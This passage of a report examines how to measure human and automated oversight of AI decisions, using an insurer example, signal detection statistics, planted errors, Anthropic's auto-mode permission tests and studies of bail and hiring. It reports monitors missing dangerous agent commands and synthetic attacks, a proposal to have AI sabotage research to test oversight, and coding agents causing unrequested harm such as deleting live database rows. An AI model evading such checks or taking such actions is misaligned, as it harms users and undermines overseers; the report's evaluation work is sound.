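| A grows more trusting | 1.30 | 69% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| Someone who approves everything | – | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |

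Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, rises as A becomes more trusting, even though she now misses nearly a third of the errors. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so the roughly nine false alarms she avoids in every 1,000 files more than offset the four extra errors she misses. An insurer that scored its reviewers by accuracy would reward her for checking less strictly.

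Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found accuracy misleading in the opposite direction. They had five AI models oversee an AI assistant that recommended restaurants, and analysed 4,551 judgments on 19 tasks. Each task listed several requirements, such as good food at a low price. The assistant recommended an option that either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and the evidence of the violation was always on the screen. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its own checking across conditions. In the most elaborate version, it said it had specifically re-examined the requirement in question.

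They also varied whether each customer review on the screen carried the name of the restaurant it described. Without the names, the pooled results were:

| Account of the checking | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
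| Detailed, with the extra claim | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers caught almost every error throughout but became more likely to reject sound work. A manager who saw only the accuracy column might conclude that they had become worse at spotting errors and buy a more capable model. A cheaper remedy was to add the restaurants' names, which cut false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected models when the account was most elaborate.

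The small changes in d′ deserve little weight. Each row covers about 285 wrong recommendations. The overseers missed roughly four of these when they saw no account and none when they saw a detailed one, so the rise from 2.42 to 2.66 depends largely on four cases. The study also had no human reviewers, and because the evidence was always visible, it does not show whether a confident account can distract an overseer from a well-hidden error.

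The value of a stricter threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common errors are. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the recommendations were wrong, the shift caused by the detailed account would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. At the insurer, where 2% of recommendations are wrong, a missed error would have to be over 700 times as harmful.

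### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic used a planted error to measure how often people catch a dangerous command among a coding agent's permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

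The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, and subtraction gives the remaining cells of the table.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
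| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Habit is the obvious explanation, since every harmless prompt gives a tester another reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Selection may also have contributed. Testers who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner than those who read each one, so careless testers may have been over-represented late in the sessions.

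Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their d′. If they also rejected 13.6% of harmless commands, they could not tell harmful commands from harmless ones. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands, in line with the 97% approval rate among ordinary users, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is weak but better than guessing. The experiment gives no false-alarm rate for the automated check either, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic cites as evidence of the check's usefulness that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a blocked action, but this figure does not separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

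The testers were not working on their own projects. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at stake, and someone in a test environment could reasonably think that nothing there was worth protecting. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Because these effects could lower or raise the catch rate, 13.6% is a poor estimate of what developers catch in their daily work.

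Anthropic was also testing its own product. It published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default, and in October 2026 it said it would extend the change to most Claude apps. The automated check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and clearly dangerous commands probably fall into those categories. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful than these testers to match the check's 89%, so it probably does catch more clearly dangerous commands than people do.

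Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools on his weblog, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the commands through. He was more doubtful about the announcement's claim that auto mode had stopped every attempted prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads) in a test Anthropic had commissioned, and he asked for more independent confirmation.

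Low detection rates also occur outside coding. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the errors were false statements or omissions.

### Fake threats and rare targets

Airports have used planted errors for far longer. Screeners who X-ray luggage may almost never see a bomb, so many airports project pre-recorded images of guns, knives and explosives onto the images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require such a system. It is meant to improve detection, and it also identifies screeners who miss too much. Some projected images look unrealistic because they contain visual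 artefacts or show implausible scenarios. If screeners learn to recognise the artefacts, their scores will improve without their getting better at finding real guns.

Airports want screeners to see threats more often because people are more likely to miss rare ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a laboratory search task in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%. Training does not remove the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards. Targets in real work can be even rarer than the 1% in that experiment. Breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according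 to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Much of the effect is a change in criterion. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* concludes from earlier experiments that when targets become rare, people become less willing to report them, so detection and false alarms fall together. This happened to the more trusting version of Reviewer A, whose detection rate fell to 69% with no loss of sensitivity. But the review also reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Being more willing to report targets would not help a searcher find a gun she never looked at.

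*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tests whether an AI reviewer that expects few errors searches less or tolerates more of the errors it sees. The model checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure in the draft, and could look up any of nine lines in the original company filings. When told that only 3% of the drafts were wrong, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when told the true rate, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The model corrected the error in every review where it looked up a line that exposed it, so it had not become more tolerant of errors it saw. The result shows that a belief about the error rate can lower detection by itself, but it doesn't indicate how far people's effort would fall, because it comes from one model following costs written into its prompt.

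### How the planting rate changes vigilance

The insurer's reviewers normally meet 20 errors in every 1,000 recommendations. If a tester adds 20 faulty recommendations, they meet 40 errors in 1,020, or 3.9%, and if the tester adds 200, they meet 220 in 1,200, or 18%. Reviewers who learn after each decision which recommendations were planted will come to expect errors more often, and they will probably look harder and reject more readily.

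This is desirable up to a point as a way of keeping reviewers alert. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to counter the low-prevalence effect, including forcing slower responses and adding a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into periods when targets were rare. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they shifted searchers' criterion for reporting a target. The benefit may not carry over to every setting or exceed that of the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

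Planting errors frequently can make the measured detection rate unrepresentative of ordinary work. Suppose that frequent planted errors keep Reviewer A's criterion at 0.52, and that it drifts to 1.30 in months without them. She will catch 90% of errors during the test but only 69% in an ordinary month. The 90% figure stays accurate for as long as the office keeps planting errors at that rate, but if it tests only for the two weeks before an audit, the figure applies only to those two weeks. An office that wants to know how reviewers behave on ordinary days must plant errors rarely enough not to change their expectations, so it will take longer to collect a usable number of results.

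Feedback complicates this further, since a reviewer who never hears that she missed something has less reason to change her expectations. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools earlier experiments to study how feedback shifts the criterion. An office can withhold feedback until the end of a measurement period, and give it promptly when the aim is to train people.

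### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are useful only if reviewers treat them like real ones. Mahmud tested this with AI reviewers of hardware code. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a real bug written by an AI system, and a version with an artificial bug made by changing a single element, such as an operator. The twelve models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504, about a threefold difference. They wrongly rejected the correct versions about equally often in both comparisons. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a bug written by an AI system sits in code that was generated to look right.

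The planted test would have given a detection rate of 98.2%, while the real bugs gave 94.4%. Other studies report much wider gaps. In the test of the database score, the checks that relied on an AI judge withheld 70–90% of planted errors, but the score as a whole withheld only 43.7% of the system's own wrong answers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that every AI system it tested as a reviewer of scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

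Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) report the largest drop in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. They tested five AI models as code reviewers and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a reviewer finds most of the errors and most of its objections are correct. The score was 0.847 on synthetic errors and 0.066 on real pull requests, the batches of changes that programmers submit for review. F1 also falls when a reviewer raises more false alarms, so this 92% drop does not measure the fall in detection alone. F1 was also fifteen times lower for large changes than for small ones, so if the real pull requests were longer than the synthetic samples, length could explain part of the difference.

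Planted errors are not always easier to find than real ones. In *DataTrace* (2026), AI agents had to find the cause of faults in data systems. The strongest model found the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones, the next strongest 19% and 45%, and the weakest did about equally badly on both. However, the comparison used only ten real incidents, nearly all of the same broad kind, while the planted faults were more varied. An adversary can also make planted errors harder to catch than natural ones. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, tested Anthropic's auto mode with synthetic attacks, and auto mode's check still missed 7% of them after improvements. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies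 run a similar exercise, instructing an AI system to sabotage research and counting how many attempts their oversight catches.

All of these comparisons involve AI reviewers. Human reviewers may well share the weakness, since they should also notice an altered number that clashes with the rest of a file, but the size of the gap for people is uncertain. The kind of error also affects the result. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten scientific papers, and the AI reviewers struggled particularly with omissions. Seven errors were missed by every system. A tester who finds it easier to alter a sentence than to remove a necessary one convincingly will plant too few omissions and overestimate the detection rate.

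The insurer's tester can narrow the gap by reusing natural errors from old files. Errors that reviewers once caught tend to be easy to spot, while those discovered only through a customer's complaint tend to be hard, so he should include both and report the results separately.

### Errors that nobody planted

A software fault can test reviewers by accident. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores calls to its child-welfare hotline by risk, and call workers see the score when deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the tool, which made some of the displayed scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed scores and the scores the tool should have produced. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed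 score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

This is better evidence of working oversight than a test with planted errors could give, because the errors were real and the workers did not know about them. It also shows that people do not simply accept whatever score a machine displays. But the result is a difference in how often workers followed the score, not a detection rate. The recalculated score is what the tool would have shown without the fault. It is not ground truth, because the tool can misjudge a family even when it works as designed. The finding also cannot be generalized to other kinds of error. A worker may notice that a score clashes with the case history, but she has no such clue when the history is incomplete.

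Many organisations could learn from accidental faults like this one. When engineers fix a bug in the insurer's model, they can rerun the affected claims through the corrected version, list the recommendations that change, and count how many of those reviewers had already reversed. They also need a sample of unaffected claims for comparison, because some reviewers reverse more recommendations of every kind.

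A retrospective traces errors that escaped detection back to the reviews they passed. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies take a random sample of AI-generated work and record whether a person reviewed it, how thoroughly, and how much AI tools helped. The companies would also record any defect that emerged, how serious it was and when it was discovered. They would then report defects and time to discovery at each level of severity.

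Suppose the insurer's reviewers reverse 900 wrong recommendations in ten weeks. Six months later, complaints and audits have uncovered 60 more errors from the same period. The investigator finds that ten never reached a reviewer because of a routing fault. Reviewers had correctly reversed another five, but an update restored the original decisions. Reviewers had approved the other 45. More attentive reviewing could have prevented only those 45. The office should fix the routing and the update separately.

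Counting only the missed errors discovered so far gives a detection rate of 900 ÷ 945, or 95%. The random sample of approvals in the earlier example put the number of missed errors at about 97, including those not yet discovered, which gives 90%. Retrospectives therefore make oversight look better than it is, especially in the latest weeks, because those errors have had the least time to surface. Chan and colleagues add that the tests and monitoring that reveal defects may work better on human mistakes than on those of AI systems, in which case even a long wait would not reveal them all.

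Two reviewers who check the same files independently can provide an estimate of what they both missed. Suppose that one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught 8 of the 12 errors that the first had found, so she seems to catch about two-thirds of errors. If so, her 10 finds are two-thirds of the total, and about 15 errors exist. In general,

total errors ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

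Together, the reviewers found 14 different errors, which leaves about one undiscovered. Before making this estimate, an assessor must remove false alarms from the lists. The reviewers must also work without seeing each other's notes, because copied findings would inflate the overlap and lower the estimate.

Even when reviewers are kept strictly separate, the estimate usually runs low, because the same errors tend to be easy for everyone. For example, two reviewers might each have a 90% chance of catching each of ten easy errors and a 10% chance of catching each of ten hard ones. On average, each would find 10 errors and 8.2 would be found by both, so the formula would give about 12 errors when there are 20. The large overlap on easy errors makes both reviewers look thorough, so the formula underestimates how many hard errors they both missed.

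Anthropic's experiment offers a rare chance to check the formula, because every dangerous command was planted and the true total is known. We can treat the testers as one reviewer and the automated check as the other. The testers caught 143 commands and the automated check caught 937, with 137 caught by both. The formula gives a total of 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or 978, but the true total was 1,053. It implies that 35 commands escaped both reviewers, when 110 did. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked and only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the automated check missed were also harder for people to catch.

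## Measuring how much the human changes the outcome

An organisation cannot tell from a detection rate whether having a reviewer improves its decisions, because a reviewer who catches most errors may still do net harm if she also reverses enough correct recommendations. Researchers have tried to measure the reviewer's effect on the outcome by calculating how far final decisions depart from what the machine's output would predict, or by comparing results with and without the human.

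### The human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculate the human share of a decision with information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty. Let Y be the machine's output and Z the final action. Then

human share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty about a result in bits. It is the sum of p × −log₂ p over all possible results, where p is the probability of each result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. If an insurer pays 80% of claims and refuses 20%, the entropy is 0.72 bits, which is lower than the fair coin's because someone who always guesses "pay" will usually be right. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final action for someone who knows only how often each action occurs. H(Z|Y) is the average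 uncertainty that remains once that person also knows the machine's output.

The share is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the final action, and 1 if the two are statistically independent.

Reviewer A reverses 2.78% of the AI's recommendations, so out of 1,000 claims the insurer pays about 783 and refuses 217, which makes H(Z) 0.754 bits. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the final decision 97.22% of the time, so H(Z|Y) is 0.183 bits. A's share is 0.183 ÷ 0.754, or 0.24. Reviewer B, who reverses 2.78% of recommendations at random, also scores 0.24, because the calculation does not use the ground truth. Each reviewer changed fewer than 3% of the recommendations, so 0.24 does not mean that either of them decided a quarter of the claims. The score is higher than the reversal rate because entropy weights rare outcomes heavily.

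A reviewer who tossed a coin for every claim would score 1. A reviewer who approved everything unread would score 0, but so would a careful reviewer of a faultless system, because she would never have a reason to reverse anything. Better reviewing can lower the score. A perfect reviewer, who reversed only the 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, would score 0.19.

The model assumes that the people, the machine and the mix of cases do not change, and that the analyst knows the relevant probabilities or can estimate them from a long log. Learning, fatigue and software updates all violate the first assumption. When an update cuts the AI's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, A's share falls to about 0.15 even though she works as before, and a figure calculated across the update would describe neither period. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it stabilizes,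 and checking how much it changes when the assumed probabilities do.

Y must also include everything the machine shows the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer reverses a recommendation whenever the AI displays a confidence below 60%. The AI's output fully determines her decisions, but an analyst who logged only its recommendation, "pay" or "refuse", would credit her with a share of them.

### A weapon whose operator has the last word

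Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imagined weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or not. The operator sees the classification, herself observes a separate property of the object, and decides whether to engage. The weapon cannot overrule her. Douer and Meyer assume that she is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the classifications are, and agrees with the weapon's designers about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

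The operator's share depends mainly on how her sensitivity, d′, compares with the machine's. If the machine's d′ is more than twice hers, her share is below 20%, and if it is more than three times hers, her share is close to 0. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because she learns little from a poor machine. Her share can also rise if her decisions weigh errors differently from the machine's. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share rises from under 10% to 40–50% once her response criterion is more than ten times larger or smaller than the machine's.

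The operator in this analysis is careful and has enough authority, but her share is low because it is rational for her to follow the more accurate source. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They also find that her share is the same whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she aborts, because the model leaves out time. An operator with two seconds to abort has less control than one whose approval the weapon must wait for.

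People do not always defer as much as they should. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory study in which 60 students sorted simulated factory items into intact and defective by the length of a rectangle, with help from a red or green light. Some students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, which held their own d′ to 1. When the light had a d′ of 2.3, their best strategy would have given them a 12% share. Their measured share was 46%, and their d′ with the light's help was 2.0, so they would have done better to copy the light. In the study's other three conditions, the measured share ranged from 2 percentage points below the optimum to 13 above it.

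### Causal share and quality

It may seem a serious objection that A, who catches 90% of errors, and B, who does not read the files, get the same score. Douer and Meyer can reply that their model measures a person's causal contribution, and that the quality of the contribution is a separate question. In later work they gave that question its own measure. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, score how reasonable a single action was, given what the person knew at the time:

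reasonability = e^U(chosen action) ÷ e^U(best action)

Here U is the expected value of an action. In the paper's example, a machine flags a signal, but the operator's own observation strongly suggests there is none. Given both, the probability of a signal is only 8%. Ignoring the flag has an expected value of 7.6 points, against −8.4 for acting on it, so her decision to ignore it scores 1. The score is still 1 if the signal turns out to be real and she loses 20 points.

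This is a fair way to judge a person after an accident, but the number depends on the units used to measure value. Suppose a reviewer makes a decision whose expected cost is £500 higher than the best decision's. Her reasonability is e^−0.5, or 0.61, if the insurer measures cost in thousands of pounds, but practically 0 if it measures cost in pounds.

The reply is right that influence and quality are different, but the share does not quite measure causal influence either. A reviewer who reverses every recommendation determines every outcome, yet her share is 0 because anyone who knows the AI's recommendation can predict her decision. The formula measures how unpredictable the reviewer's decisions are given the AI's recommendations, which matches influence only if her departures from them are neither random nor mechanical.

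The share is most useful before an organisation deploys a system. If a realistic model of the planned arrangement gives the reviewer a share near 0, the organisation should not count her as a second safeguard or hold her liable for results she barely affects. The share would be useless as a performance target, because a reviewer can raise it by reversing claims at random. Both the original paper and *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a demonstration of the model, call the work an initial step.

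### Comparing outcomes with and without review

An office can run a randomised trial to find out whether review improves decisions. Before anyone opens a file, software randomly assigns the claim to review or no review. If the claim is not reviewed, the AI's recommendation takes effect. An assessor who knows neither the claim's group nor the decision made then determines the correct decision, and the office compares the two groups' error rates. Without random assignment, an office might send its hardest claims to reviewers, which would make review look harmful.

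For every 1,000 claims, reviewer A removes 18 errors and adds 9.8, while reviewer B removes 0.6 and adds 27.2. The table splits the remaining errors by type, assuming each reviewer treats recommendations to pay and to refuse the same way.

| Per 1,000 claims | Wrongful payments | Wrongful refusals | All errors | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Reviewer A | 3.6 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 0.24 |
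| Reviewer B | 21.0 | 25.7 | 46.7 | 0.24 |
| Perfect reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Coin-tosser | 106 | 394 | 500 | 1 |

A's review cuts wrongful payments by more than three-quarters but doubles wrongful refusals, because most of the correct recommendations she could mistakenly reverse are to pay. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, even her review does slightly more harm than good.

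With p for the AI's error rate, h for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, review reduces the total number of errors only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f

A reduces total errors as long as the AI's error rate is above about 1.1%. After the update cuts that rate to 0.5%, she removes 4.5 errors per 1,000 claims and adds about 10, so the insurer would make fewer mistakes without her. A reviewer who is as skilled and careful as before can start adding more errors than she removes simply because the AI has improved.

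Such a trial requires checking many claims when errors are rare. The assessor would have to check about 3,600 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting A's benefit at the usual 5% significance level. The insurer can measure the effect of review with less work because its log already records what the AI would have done alone. If review affects a claim only by reversing the recommendation, its net effect is the number of justified reversals minus the number of mistaken ones. In the earlier example of 50,000 recommendations, that was 900 − 490, or 410 errors avoided, and the assessor had to check only the 1,390 reversals.

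A trial is worth running when review has other effects. Review may delay every payment or deter fraudsters who know that a person might check. It may also make the staff who prepare the files less careful, because they expect reviewers to catch their mistakes.

### When the decision hides the outcome

Randomisation also helps with the selective-labels problem, which arises, for example, when a judge requires an arrested person to post cash bail and so cannot learn how that person would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a comparison is still possible. They analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges made every bail decision but received a computed recommendation for a randomly chosen subset of hearings. The recommendation was based on the person's age and criminal history.

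Suppose 2,000 arrested people are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and let N be the unknown number in each group who would not offend if released without bail. In the first group, the judge works alone and releases 700 people without bail, of whom 140 offend and 560 do not. The judge's errors are the 140 who offend plus the N − 560 who had to post bail but would not have offended without it, a total of N − 420. In the second group, the judge has the tool's help and releases 740, of whom 150 offend and 590 do not, for a total of N − 440 errors. Random assignment makes N the same in both groups on average, so it cancels out in the comparison, and the judge makes 20 fewer errors with the tool. The method requires that the people arrested do not know whether the judge saw a recommendation, since knowing might affect their behaviour directly.

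A prison service could in principle evaluate human review of a risk tool in the same way, without needing to know how the prisoners it kept in custody would have behaved if released. It would learn whether review reduced errors overall, but not what the reviewers' detection rate was.

In the actual trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. The tool never decided cases alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had. They found that the tool alone would have made significantly more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would not have offended. The judges, who had the final say, therefore improved on the tool in this court, but the tool was a simple points formula, so the result is limited evidence of how judges would compare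 with a more accurate system.

The published counts, which cover 1,891 cases, also allow a check on the human share. Douer and Meyer's formula gives a share of 0.83 when the judge saw the tool's recommendation and 0.91 when the judge did not. The second figure is below 1 even though the tool cannot have influenced those decisions. This is probably because judges and the tool both respond to a person's criminal record, so they often agree independently, and the formula attributes this agreement to the tool. The 0.91 is defensible because Douer and Meyer define the share as the human's unique contribution, but only the drop from 0.91 to 0.83 reflects any influence the recommendation had. To measure how much its system influences its staff, an organisation therefore needs some cases in which they decide without seeing the output.

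### When it is acceptable to withhold review

An office can justify leaving a group of cases unreviewed if it doubts that review helps, the law allows it, and it can quickly correct mistakes. The insurer could randomise whether a person reviews small claims that the AI recommends paying, since a wrongful payment costs the company money but does not hurt the customer. It should not leave refusals unreviewed, because a wrongful refusal could leave a family unable to repair a damaged roof. For refusals it could instead vary the amount of review, for example by giving some files one reviewer and others two. No one should let a weapon fire or a prison release people without human review just to create a control group. The Wisconsin design suits these settings better because a person decides every case, and the researchers evaluate what the machine alone would have decided without acting on it.

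Leaving review untested is also ethically harmful. Customers whose claims go to B are worse off than they would be with no reviewer, and nobody will find out unless someone makes the comparison. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, recommends that regulators not rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or adds to it.

A staged comparison avoids the risk to customers. The insurer can take old claims whose correct outcomes are known and assign copies at random to reviewers with the AI's recommendation, to reviewers without it, and to the AI alone. This measures what reviewers can do when they are undisturbed and know they are being studied, but not what they do on a busy working day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the experimental literature on similar grounds, because most of the controlled studies use artificial checking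 tasks and proxy measures.

That literature gives little reason to assume that adding a person improves a good system. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, which found that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding standard, because a combination can fail it and still do better than people working without AI. That may be the comparison that matters to a hospital that does not intend to let software work alone.

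### Overseers and discrimination

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory AI system from affecting their decisions. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants twelve times, either to hire someone for a task of adding numbers or to lend money in an economic game. The applicants had already done the task or played the game, and participants earned more if they chose well.

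Some participants decided without AI. Others received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed both models equally often. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic model turned it into a preference for men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic model. The experiment supports this, because participants could reject any recommendation and still favoured men when they used that model.

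The experiment shows how advice from an AI affects people's choices, but it does not measure how much adding human overseers to an AI changes the outcome, because it had no group in which the models decided alone. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They may therefore have weakened the generic model's bias without removing it. They also lost some of its accuracy, since most would have earned significantly more by following it every time. The data are public, so someone could estimate the overseers' effect by comparing their choices with what the models would have chosen for the same pairs of applicants.

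In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An overseer who rejects a fair recommendation in order to pick someone of her own nationality increases the human share, which is another reason not to treat a high share as good in itself. There is little evidence from real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report that few studies have compared the fairness of human, automated and combined hiring decisions.

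### Manual approval and an automated check

Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions is one of the few such comparisons from a product in daily use. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The severity scale ran from 0, for harm such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for company-wide and irreversible harm such as leaking all of a company's source code. "Serious" meant 7 or more, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested.

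The main difficulty is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and Anthropic's safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The percentages would then mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, and auto mode would look slightly worse. If the systems had flagged equal numbers, auto mode would look much better. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

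The users chose their own mode. They had also all agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, so they may differ from other customers. Every session in the comparison had either manual approval or the automated check, so the figures do not show how much harm either prevented compared with no check.

Anthropic could settle much of this by setting the default mode at random for new users and grading a random sample of all their sessions. Its staggered rollout allows a weaker comparison, because the default changed for some plans in August 2026 while enterprise customers still had to opt in. If serious harm declined more on those plans than among enterprise customers over the same weeks, the new default would be a plausible cause.

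In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. This result supports the same conclusion as the flagged sessions, without their selection problem. Auto mode probably prevents more harm than habitual clicking, but how much more in ordinary work is unknown.

### Safer decisions with less human control

If that is right, a company can make its system safer by taking decisions away from people. Suppose the insurer replaces its reviewers with an automated check that catches 80% of wrong recommendations and wrongly reverses 0.5% of correct ones. The check removes 16 errors per 1,000 claims and adds 4.9, which leaves 8.9. That is fewer than A's 11.8 or B's 46.7, but the human share of these decisions falls to 0.

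Keeping B for the sake of human control would be hard to defend when customers are worse off for it. Whether to replace A is harder to decide, because her value goes beyond the errors she catches this month. An automated check built from data similar to the AI's may miss the same things, and a new kind of fraud could get past both. If the check deteriorates and nobody reads the files any more, the insurer may not notice until customers complain. It could guard against this by having A review a random sample of claims, which would cost much less than full review.

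Douer and Meyer suggest either letting advanced systems run without people or limiting how much organisations automate. They worry that organisations will otherwise keep people in place only to satisfy regulations, and expose them to blame for results they hardly influenced. They also find that people contribute significantly when they have independent information or choose actions better than the machine. For example, a reviewer who telephones the builder about a suspicious invoice has information that is not in the file. This suggests another option, which is to move people to such tasks instead of asking them to repeat the machine's work.

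Safety and human control should be reported separately. If harmful outcomes fall after a company automates its checks, that is evidence of improved safety, but not evidence that the company's staff have retained control.

### Control exercised in advance

Both ways of measuring influence start from the machine's output, so they miss how people shaped it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review overall performance. Suppose the insurer's managers instruct the system to pay storm claims under £500 without photographs, and this changes 60 of the day's 1,000 recommendations from "refuse" to "pay". If no reviewer reverses them, the human share of those decisions is 0, although managers determined all 60. A trial of review would also miss the managers' influence, because the rule would apply to both groups.

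Coding agents present the same problem. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject permission requests, and one rejected plan may change the next hundred commands. If the user then approves all of those commands, the log will show a hundred approvals even though the user's earlier rejection changed what the agent did.

To measure this earlier control, engineers can rerun a sample of past claims with and without the rule, list the decisions that differ, and ask the managers which of those they meant to change. If 60 decisions differ and the managers intended 51 of them, the rule has an effect but is imprecise, because it also changed nine decisions they did not mean to change. If none differ, the rule had no effect on the sampled claims. This test is a practical version of the tracking condition, which requires that the system would have behaved differently if people's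 reasons had been different.

A rerun is harder with an agent because its first changed step alters everything that follows. Engineers would have to repeat each task several times to separate the rule's effect from chance. A rerun also tests the rule only on the kinds of case already on file. Managers whose rules worked well for last year's storms may not learn that those rules worked badly for this year's flood until they review the totals, after the insurer has refused the claims.

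## Review time, workload and coverage

The earlier examples let Reviewer A catch 90% of the insurer's errors across all 1,000 daily claims. She could not do that in the 43 seconds that she and her colleague have for each claim. A careful check of a storm claim means looking at the photographs, comparing the invoice with the policy and perhaps finding out whether the builder exists. If that takes three minutes, the day's claims need 50 hours of review, and the office has 12. The workload ratio expresses the shortage as one number:

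workload ratio = review time needed ÷ review time available

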